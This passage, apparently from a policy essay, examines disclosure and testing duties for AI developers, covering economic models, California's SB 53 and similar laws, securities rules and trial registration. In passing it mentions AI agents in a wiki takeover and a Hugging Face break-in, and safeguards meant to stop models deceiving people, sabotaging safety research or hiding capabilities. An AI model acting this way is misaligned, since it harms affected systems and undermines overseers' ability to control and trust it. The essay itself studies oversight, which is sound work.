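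News from outside can also lead a company to disclose. If investors learn something bad independently, they think less of silent firms, and some results that were too bad to publish become worth publishing. Jung and Kwon pointed out that this can expose earlier concealment. When managers respond to a leak with information showing that matters are less bad than people feared, investors can infer that the managers had been withholding it. OpenAI released six misalignment reports soon after the story of the German wiki broke. That timing fits this pattern, but it would also fit a company that had needed time to decide how to report such cases.

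### Why a duty to disclose can lead to fewer tests

Requiring every developer to publish its results would work well if the 75 developers in the example had already tested. The public would see 75 scores instead of 50, and nobody would suspect the other 25 developers of hiding anything. But those 75 developers decided to test when they were free to hide a bad score, and some might not test if they had to publish the result.

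If developers are free to stay silent, one that tests has a two-thirds chance of scoring above 1/3, and such scores average 2/3. Otherwise it stays silent, and customers value its model at 1/3. Before testing, it can therefore expect customers to value its model at (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9 on average. A developer that doesn't test gets 1/3. Testing is worth the difference, 2/9 or about 0.22, so a developer will test if testing costs less than that.

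Under a mandate that everyone obeys, silence can only mean that a developer has not tested, so customers assume the average score of 1/2. A developer that tests must publish whatever it finds, so its expected score is also 1/2. Because testing gains it nothing, even a small cost deters it, and the public sees no scores instead of the 50 it saw before the mandate.

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) found a weaker version of the same effect in a fuller model. Firms test less under a mandate, but testing keeps some value because a firm that knows how dangerous its product is can set a better price. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and the number of units sold is 10 minus the price and minus the harm that buyers expect. The harm is either 2 or 6, with equal odds. A firm that must disclose earns 16 if the harm is 2 and 4 if it is 6,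 an average of 10. A firm that has not tested earns 9, so testing is worth 1. If the firm may hide a harm of 6, it then earns as much as an untested firm, which is at most 9 because buyers suspect that a silent firm may be hiding something. When the harm is 2, it still earns 16, at least 7 more than an untested firm. Since this happens half the time, testing is worth at least 3.5.

Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A mandate gives buyers all the results that exist and spares firms that haven't tested from unfair suspicion. Under voluntary disclosure, firms test more, but the extra tests help buyers only when the results are favourable, because firms hide the bad ones. The extra testing is therefore a weak argument against making AI developers disclose dangerous results, unless developers act on the bad results they hide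 or someone leaks them. The public could learn what tobacco companies knew from leaked papers only because the companies had done the research and kept records of it.

Less testing is not always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers who may stay silent have too much reason to gather information, because some of what they learn only helps them get a better price and does not make the product more valuable. The paper also found that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable.

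*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) showed that Shavell's result depends on the buyer and seller knowing equally little before any investigation. In the paper's main example, an owner has lived in a house for ten years and suspects there is water under the foundations. If the law requires owners to disclose what a surveyor finds, those with the most reason to worry avoid hiring one, so that buyers will mistake their houses for better ones. A developer whose engineers have noticed warning signs in a model is in much the same position, and a duty to disclose gives it the most reason to avoid the tests that are most worth running.

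Even so, the duty to disclose did better than voluntary disclosure in Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, because owners who are free to hide bad news never share it with buyers who could repair the damage. Voluntary disclosure did better only under further assumptions, such as that owners make repairs before selling. Bar-Gill and Porat also proposed a compromise, a duty to disclose after the contract is signed, which discourages investigation less than one that applies beforehand. That might work for a house with termites, but it would work less well for an AI model, which could harm people between its release and the disclosure.

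### What the model leaves out

The safety-score example assumes that a test doesn't change the AI model, but in practice a developer can often fix the problems a test finds. Suppose any developer with a score below 0.5 can raise it to 0.5 at no cost. After repairs, half of the tested developers score 0.5 and the rest average 0.75. Under a mandate, a developer can then expect 0.625 if it tests and 0.5 if it doesn't, so testing is worthwhile again if it costs less than 0.125.

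A mandate also increases the reward for repairs. A developer that must publish a score of 0.1 gains 0.4 by raising it to 0.5. If it could hide the score and customers valued its model at 1/3, the same repair would gain it only about 0.17. A mandate may therefore lead fewer developers to find problems but give those who do more reason to fix them.

The effect of mandatory disclosure also depends on the liability rule. Polinsky and Shavell considered strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers who know they will be fully compensated don't need to know the risk, so mandating disclosure makes no difference. The firm still wants to know the risk because it has to pay for the harm. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was careless. Firms in the model take the required care and never pay, so the mandate discourages testing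 just as it does without liability. Strict liability would work less well for AI, because a large enough disaster could cost more than the developer can pay.

Another assumption in the disclosure models is that the people who judge a firm's silence are the people its product might hurt. With AI, many of the potential victims are not customers. A company that buys a model to write software may not care much whether the same model could help a stranger attack a hospital, and it may pay full price even if the developer has published nothing about that risk. Silence then does little harm to the developer's sales, so most of the pressure to disclose has to come from regulators and courts.

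Developers also need to test whether a model works before they sell it, and some of these tests, such as those of programming skill, provide information about danger. The disincentive created by a duty to disclose is therefore probably strongest for tests with no commercial use, such as checking whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

### Reporting duties that depend on a risk assessment

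Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply this reasoning to AI law in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a legal commentary on the Hugging Face break-in. They warn that if a reporting duty begins only when a developer carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum requirements for that assessment, the developer has an incentive to skip it or do it less rigorously.

A weak assessment can be even more useful to a developer than none, because it produces a reassuring result to publish, whereas a regulator might notice a missing assessment. For example, a developer could give a model only a few attempts at a dangerous task and truthfully report that it failed. In the economists' models, a test reveals the true score, so a firm can avoid bad news only by not testing or by hiding the result. An AI developer can also choose a test that is unlikely to find the problem, much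 as the 16 Cities Study averaged smoke-free offices with smoky ones.

A duty to report incidents can similarly discourage a developer from investigating them. Reuters' sources described resistance inside OpenAI to a wider search for incidents like the wiki takeover, though the company denied that its lawyers had discouraged such a search. If the account is accurate, it is the closest known case in AI of a company trying not to discover bad news, but it does not show that a reporting duty was the reason.

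The most direct remedy is a law that requires certain tests and sets a standard for them. Polinsky and Shavell accept that disclosure duties would do no harm if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that the government learns about problems without punishing whoever found them. Companies would then have less to lose by finding a problem, but the public would not learn which company's model had it. METR and other evaluators have argued that regular reports on a fixed schedule would give developers less reason to rush an assessment just before a release.

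Bar-Gill and Porat note that a right to stay silent is worth little if a buyer can ask, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" and the law requires an honest answer. A regulator with the power to compel answers could ask a developer the same question, and could also ask which tests its staff had proposed and its managers had rejected. This would make it harder for the developer to feign ignorance, if the penalties for lying were high enough.

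### Written records open to courts and the public

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper and two co-authors, argues for disclosure duties. It says the law should require written records because companies in dangerous industries otherwise do better if nobody writes the dangers down. It quotes a 2016 legal guide warning businesses that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design fault, the email could later help someone who sues the company. Companies have sometimes lost cases in this way, as Ford did in *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a California case about a fire in a Pinto.

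Casper and his co-authors list fifteen aims for AI regulation. Nine would require developers to document things such as their risk assessments, security measures or procedures for shutting a model down. Another would give the public redacted versions of those records and the authorities full ones, and another would let courts compare a developer's records with those of its competitors. When their paper appeared in February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions it covered, which included the EU, China and the United States, provided for that comparison.

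They expect these rules to improve conduct as well as records. A manager who knows that a court may one day read the company's risk assessment, alongside a competitor's more thorough one, has a reason to do the work properly. They call this the "7D effect", short for the "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds". ("Discoverable" is the legal term for records that an opponent in a lawsuit can demand to see.)

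This answers part of the testing problem. In the worked example, a mandate discouraged testing because customers treated an untested model as average. If courts and regulators also held the lack of a test against the developer, at a cost of 0.1, the developer would test whenever testing cost less than that. However, the argument rests on reasoning about incentives, some legal advice and an old court case. Casper and his co-authors do not measure whether companies behaved better after a documentation rule came in.

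Casper and his co-authors also reply to two objections. The first is that the rules would be a burden. They answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list, including risk assessments. This is a fair answer for those three companies but does little to address the burden on smaller ones. The second objection is that the records would lead to stricter regulation or more lawsuits. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people that it was needed, and that a democratic society should not need protection from such evidence. This is a convincing defence of the policy, but it also confirms that developers have something to fear from thorough records.

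Comparing developers' records works only if at least one developer has written a thorough assessment. If all the assessments were equally thin, a court would find nothing unusual about any of them. This could happen without a secret agreement like the one the cigarette companies made in 1953, because each developer could copy the least demanding assessment that a competitor had used without penalty. A legal minimum standard for assessments would prevent this, because a court could then measure each developer against the law as well as against its competitors.

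## Published safety frameworks and system cards

California's SB 53 holds the largest frontier developers mainly to standards they write themselves. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose nearly the same duties in nearly the same words.

California's lawmakers settled on this approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the new bill dropped annual independent audits and a duty to disclose details of testing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Developers only have to explain whether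 and how they manage the worst risks.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a reasonable case that mandated transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Tests named in a 2025 statute might have been useless by 2026. But without detailed rules, the developer decides most of what the public learns. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

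### Who has to publish

*California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's copy of the act, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must meet all the act's requirements. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework and publish only a basic report at release, but they must still report critical safety incidents, respect the act's whistleblower protections and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

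The two thresholds measure computing power and revenue rather than danger. A company that reaches a dangerous capability with less computing power has no duties under the law, and a laboratory with billions in investment but little revenue does not count as "large". The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

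A catastrophic risk is defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

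Under a similar definition, cigarette companies would have had nothing to report, because smoking kills people one at a time. Most of what the eight states allege against OpenAI also falls outside the definition. A chatbot that reinforces delusions or gives dangerous medical advice could harm thousands of people in separate conversations without creating a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

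### The framework

A large developer's framework must cover ten matters. It must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide that a model has dangerous capabilities and how it tests for them, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews all this before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover outside assessors, relevant standards, the security of unreleased models, the response to critical safety incidents, internal governance, updates to the framework, and risks from internal use.

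The act requires the developer to address each matter but sets no standard for how well. A framework could meet the requirement on thresholds with either a precise score on a named test or a paragraph about expert judgment. The RAISE Act is slightly stricter because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten matters. New York's regulator can also add reporting and publication requirements by regulation.

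Once the framework is public, the developer must comply with it and can be fined for a breach. This is the most important change from the earlier voluntary frameworks, under which a developer that broke its commitments risked only criticism. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

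### The report at release

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A system card counts if it contains the required information. Every report must include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow their safety frameworks.

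SB 53's timing rule deals fairly well with the delays of 2025. If the act had covered Grok 4, xAI could not lawfully have waited six weeks after the release to publish its card. Google said its Gemini 2.5 Pro card was late because the first release was experimental, but that probably would not excuse the delay either, because the duty begins when outsiders can use the model. The act exempts only access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, though a company might try to stretch that exemption to cover a public preview.

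Developers have more freedom over updates because they decide how much a model must change before it needs a new report. Their framework must explain how they decide this, but a developer could still improve a model in several small steps without ever having to publish a new report.

The duty to disclose outside involvement is also weak, because a developer that let nobody else test its model can satisfy it by saying so. Readers at least learn that the results come from the company alone, which readers of the 16 Cities Study never did. SB 315 goes further and will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reported in September that Newsom had also signed two bills on audits and independent assessments of AI systems.

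### Redactions and false statements

SB 53 lets developers black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. The description lets readers see that something is missing and ask about it. However, the law does not expressly give Cal OES, the state office that receives reports, the power to demand the full text.

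The act also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban applies to speeches and advertisements as well as the required documents. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, an exception that lawmakers added in the final round of amendments.

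This is the rule that most directly addresses what the cigarette companies did in 1954. A developer would be in breach if it told the public there was no evidence its model could help build a weapon when its own tests showed that it could. But the ban penalizes lying and does little to expose it, so someone would first have to discover the tests.

### How the four sets of rules compare

The state laws now share thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert to clients. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's figures. Some later summaries still describe the original version. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues,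 2026) lists New York's thresholds as $100 million in computing costs and 100 victims.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties begin a year later. The Senate-passed version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make companies easier to compare.

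The European Union's AI Act instead places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign it, but providers that do not sign still have to meet the Act's duties by other means.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
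| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | AI Act duties from August 2025; European Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Companies with full duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Any size |
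| Framework | Public, with redactions | Public and "in detail", with redactions | Public, with redactions | Full version to the EU's AI Office; public summary where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Report at release | Public summaries of assessments and results | Public summaries of assessments and results | Public summaries of assessments and results | Full report to the AI Office; public summary on the same condition |
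| Outside involvement | Developer reports its extent | Developer reports its extent | Developer reports its extent; annual independent audit | External evaluation expected, with exceptions |
| Risk from internal use | Confidential summaries, by default every three months | Confidential summaries, by default every three months | Confidential summaries, by default every three months | No separate quarterly summary |

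For released models, the American laws give regulators little more information than they give the public, while the EU code gives the regulator far more and can leave the public with less. EU officials can therefore catch a misleading summary more easily by comparing it with the full report, if they have the staff and the will to do so. Under the American laws, journalists, rival companies and watchdog groups can look for mistakes without waiting for an official.

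### The confidential channel for internal use

Under SB 53, a developer can use a model inside the company for months without publishing anything about it, because the duty to publish begins with release. California's lawmakers considered making developers publish their assessments of internal models but dropped the idea late in the process. Instead, large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule and notify the office in writing. In New York, a developer can use a different schedule only if the regulator agrees.

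Cal OES must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to see them, and the state's public records law does not apply to them. The office will publish an annual report on critical safety incidents with the companies' names removed, but the act does not require a similar report on internal-use summaries. The act also omits the summaries from its list of reports that the state may pass to the legislature or the federal government. New York's regulator may share such summaries with other government bodies.

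Confidential reporting gives a developer less reason to avoid a test than publication does, because a bad result harms the developer less when only a small office sees it. The channel also covers the models outsiders know least about. But a confidential report helps only if its readers can understand it and act on it, and SB 53 does not specify what Cal OES should do with a worrying summary.

The duty has other gaps. The developer must send a summary of "any assessment", so it has nothing to send if it has made none. However, its framework must say how it assesses internal risks, and it must follow that framework. The act also does not define internal use, so a company might argue that an experiment during training is not "use".

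In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in that July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the agents involved ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, that the company deliberately omitted or removed safeguards during such experiments, and that it had assured the public that the experiments were strictly controlled. The first page cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and nuisance, which cover far more than catastrophic risk. In August, OpenAI had itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

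### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, meaning OpenAI thought the model could help cause serious harm through hacking.

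Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports a dispute between OpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group said that OpenAI's safety framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. It said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing such a model, and had therefore broken a promise that was now legally binding.

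OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk was combined with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report published with the model.

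OpenAI's reply depended on its judgment about the model as well as its reading of the framework. It based that judgment on proxy tests and the opinion of its own experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, said he did not find the framework ambiguous.

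OpenAI's reading has some logic, since safeguards against a model that pursues its own course make most sense for a model that can work alone for a long time. The company's timing is harder to defend. If it knew the wording was unclear, it could have corrected the framework before the release, when nobody could have accused it of changing the rule to fit the model. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

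Publication helped in this case. Because the framework and the safety report were both public, The Midas Project could compare them within days without a leak, and OpenAI had to explain itself. But the public documents could not settle who decides what an unclear promise means.

A law that binds a company to its own published safety framework makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that completes more than three of ten steps in a test cyberattack. If the model completes four and the developer releases it anyway, anyone who sees the result can identify the breach. A competitor that promises only "appropriate safeguards" can defend almost anything it does. Both have complied with the duty to publish, but the first runs a much greater risk of a fine. Over time, lawyers will probably advise developers to make vague promises.

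Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule. Adding one would give developers a reason to write clearly, though it might also lead them to promise less.

Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53 as little more than a duty to adopt a safety plan of your choice, change it as needed and not lie about it. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. SB 53 allowed this because it requires only that a developer publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a change. A company could therefore release a model under a weakened rule weeks before explaining the change.

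Companies need some freedom to revise their frameworks, since a framework written before a new danger appeared should not bind them forever. A rule that changes take effect only after publication would preserve most of that freedom while preventing companies from using a weaker standard first and explaining it later.

### What a developer can still leave out

Publication works best against denial and inconsistency. Once a developer has reported that a model can give serious help to a weapon maker, it cannot easily claim later that the danger is an open question, as cigarette companies did about smoking for decades. Outsiders can also compare each published framework and report with the developer's advertising, its evidence to legislators and what its staff say.

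Selective testing is much harder to catch this way. Large developers must summarise the assessments they carried out under their frameworks, so a test that the framework does not mention may never be disclosed. Under such a rule, GSK would have had to disclose its unpublished Study 377 only if it had promised in advance to count it. DuPont might not have had to disclose its workers' blood tests either, because a plant's medical checks are not an assessment under a risk framework. For the same reason, a developer today might not have to disclose an engineer's observation that a model behaved strangely.

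An accurate summary can also mislead. It may say that a model failed a dangerous task without mentioning that the testers gave it five minutes, or report an average that hides one alarming result, as pooling the offices did in the 16 Cities Study. SB 53 does not require enough detail for anyone to repeat a test. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that developers often left out such detail voluntarily, and the act gives them no strong reason to add it.

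### Disclosure to investors

Securities law is a second way to get the same evidence. Companies publicly traded in the United States file annual and quarterly reports, and they announce major events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. The central test is whether information is material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to invest.

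Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, argue that regulators should start here instead of with technical thresholds. Their model is a 2023 rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that requires companies to report material cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K and to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks. They propose similar requirements for AI, along with guidance on which AI risks are material. They judge that the cybersecurity rule has made reports more timely and easier to compare. However, the rule followed twelve years of official guidance, and AI has had no comparable preparation.

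This route has some advantages over SB 53. It has no computing threshold, and an incident can count without threatening 50 people. A lawsuit over delusions or bad medical advice can be material if it could cost the company enough money. Investors can also sue over misleading statements without waiting for a state attorney general. Strauss and colleagues count 7 securities class actions over statements about AI in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in the first part of 2025.

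Early and inconclusive evidence can be material. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a case about a cold remedy that some users blamed for the loss of their sense of smell, the US Supreme Court held that reports of harm can be material without being statistically significant. An AI company therefore could not safely assume that a small sample makes a worrying test result immaterial.

Companies' actual filings are less impressive. Strauss and colleagues examined more than 7,800 Form 8-K filings about AI and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. They also cite an analysis in which 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk in their latest annual reports, and an academic study that found many of these passages superficial. *Whose Risks Count?* found that companies described AI incidents mainly as dangers to themselves.

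The materiality test partly explains that pattern. For uncertain events, courts weigh an event's probability against its size for the company. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion believes there is a 1 in 10,000 chance this year that its model will cause a disaster that bankrupts it. The expected loss to shareholders is $50 million, or 0.01% of the company's value, and many investors would ignore it. If the disaster would also do $5 trillion of damage to other people, the expected damage to them is $500 million, ten times as much. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so the test leaves out most of that harm. Courts do not apply the test as simple arithmetic, but its purpose is to protect investors.

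US securities law does not require companies to disclose every fact that is material to investors. A company must disclose only what a specific rule requires and whatever is needed to keep its other statements from being misleading. Without an SEC rule on AI incidents, a developer that says little about safety in its filings has fewer statements to correct.

Companies that have not sold shares to the public are also exempt from most of these duties, though they can still be liable for defrauding investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private in October 2025, when Strauss and colleagues wrote their paper. Strauss and colleagues blame the 2012 JOBS Act for making it easier to raise large sums without going public, and they call for Congress to reverse the change. A private developer has to report regularly to investors only once it lists its shares, which may be years after it has trained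 its first dangerous model.

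## Required tests and advance registration of studies

A developer can obey every publication rule and still keep a danger hidden by never running the test that would reveal it, by running a test too weak to find anything, or by running many tests and publishing the most reassuring result. Two of the remedies Ezell and Bucknall list, required experiments and scientific oversight, address these tactics. Drug and chemical regulators have long experience with both.

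A developer can make a model look safer without saying anything false by running a test many times and reporting only the best result. Suppose a model needs extra safeguards if it scores 40% or more on a biology test, and its score varies with the wording of the prompts. If each run has a one in five chance of scoring below 40%, a developer that runs the test ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one such score, which it can publish without mentioning the others.

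### Orders to test

In 2007 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to make companies study the safety of medicines approved for sale. According to the FDA's *Notice to Industry*, the agency can require a study when it approves a drug, or later if new information points to a serious risk. The FDA decides what the study must find out. The company writes the detailed plan, proposes a timetable and pays. If it falls behind without good cause, the FDA can fine it up to $250,000 per violation, and more if the violation continues. The agency can also treat the drug as misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell.

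The EPA specifies more of the test itself. The EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders* explains that the agency can order companies that make, import or process a chemical to produce information about it. The order must name the test methods, and the companies pay for the tests, often by forming a consortium. One EPA estimate put the cost of a set of tests at about $1.7 million in 2014 dollars, nearly half of it for a single study of the developing nervous system. Companies can also respond with existing studies that the agency has not considered, so an order can lead them to disclose research they already had.

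Regulators can require tests in stages. The EPA did this in an order on one of the PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes PFOA. It required nearly all the first-stage results within a year and planned to use them to choose further tests. An AI regulator could likewise require cheap automated tests of every model, and trials with human volunteers only if those tests could not rule out a danger.

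The chemicals law also shows how hard it can be to order a test. In March 2022 the EPA told seven companies to test whether long exposure to 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid used in chemical production, harms reproduction in earthworms and birds. The companies' trade group challenged the bird test. Judge Henderson (2024), in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, ruled for the group because the agency had relied partly on material it had not made public. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that the EPA had issued no test orders since October 2024. As of late June 2026, six and a half years after making the chemical a high priority, the EPA had not published a draft evaluation of the risk.

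An AI regulator with the same burden of proof would be worse off, because it would have to justify each test with public evidence when the developer holds most of the evidence and some of it is too hazardous to publish. A law could avoid this by automatically requiring a basic set of tests for every model above a threshold and using individual orders only for extra tests. The chemicals law already removes part of this burden. The EPA can order tests of a chemical that companies make in large quantities and that may reach many people, without first showing that it may be harmful. An AI law could similarly require tests of any chatbot with, say, 100 million users.

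Required drug studies often finish late. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, 70% of open required studies (1,147 of 1,636) were on schedule in the 2024 fiscal year. That figure overstates companies' progress because the FDA, in its *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, counts a study that is not yet due to start as on schedule. When the FDA extends the deadline for a required study in children, it also treats the new date as the original one. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, which covers drugs approved from 2011 to 2023, found that companies had completed fewer than a quarter of these pediatric studies by their original due dates, and less than 60% ten years after approval.

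Some of these delays have good reasons, since sick children are hard to recruit for trials. But companies also had little reason to fear penalties. An FDA spokesperson told RAPS that the agency had not fined any firm for missing a requirement of this kind. The maximum initial fine is $250,000, and a drug that brings in $1 billion a year earns that in a little over two hours.

For AI, a one-year deadline would often be useless because the developer might have replaced the model by then. The simplest penalty for filing results late is to block the model's release until the developer files them. A model used only internally has no release to block, so the law would need to set a fixed date, such as 30 days after internal use begins. The regulator would set the question the tests must answer and the minimum effort required, and the developer would pay for them. Requiring tests would prevent developers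 from choosing not to learn about risks, a choice that a duty to disclose can make more attractive when there is no duty to test.

### Registration before a study starts

A company that is required to test can still choose which measurements to emphasise, as GSK did with Study 329. Registration makes this easier to catch. Before a trial starts, the researchers enter its design and main outcome in a public register, and they must later report the results there. Readers can then see whether the researchers failed to report results or changed the main outcome.

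The best-known evidence that registration affects results is *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), a study of 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. All the later trials were registered with ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register, before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

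Kaplan and Irvin also checked the other outcomes that the registered trials had measured. In 12 of the 25, the treatment had a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the trial researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half of these later trials might have looked successful, much like the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their study cannot prove registration caused the fall, because other things changed between the two periods it compares. Ordinary heart care improved, so a new treatment had less room to improve outcomes. The institute also became directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out one obvious alternative explanation, that later trials more often compared new treatments with effective drugs instead of placebos.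 The share of trials using placebos hardly changed.

Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether a trial had registered before publication, which is a weaker condition than registering before it started. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had first received funding before then. The researchers running those trials could still have committed to a main outcome before seeing the results, but the study does not show that they did. Chance may also have exaggerated the difference between the earlier and later trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials and found that 33 (28%) favoured the treatment on the main outcome, a share between Kaplan and Irvin's two figures. Registration probably explains some of the fall, but how much is unknown.

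The evidence on whether researchers obey a reporting law is much firmer. A 2007 US law, clarified by a rule that took effect in 2017, requires certain trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) identified all 4,209 trials on the register whose results were due by September 2019. Only 1,722 (41%) had reported on time, and 2,686 (64%) had reported at all.

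Companies reported trials on time more often than universities did, and the US government did so least often, for 31% of its trials. But overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company ran them. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines, and found no record that it had collected any.

Seven years later, the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the studies that were very likely covered by the law. It used a different method from DeVito and colleagues, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether reporting has improved. In March, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. By then it had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*.

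Reported results can also be inconsistent. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy between the register and the article in 74% of the late-stage trials it examined from leading journals. Some of these discrepancies may be harmless, but outsiders were able to find them by using the register. DeVito and colleagues also used it to identify each of the 1,523 trials with no results.

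### A worked example: biological-risk tests

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls registering tests in advance "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The paper examined how safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and splits up its tasks. It found that the choice of scoring method could make a scaffold appear to affect safety, or reverse the apparent effect.

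*Reproducibility* (2025) proposes that conferences and journals require studies to be registered in advance, while noting that registration can make projects longer and more stressful. Such a rule would not cover the most important tests, because developers report them in system cards on their own websites, where no editor can reject them. A legal duty would be needed for those tests.

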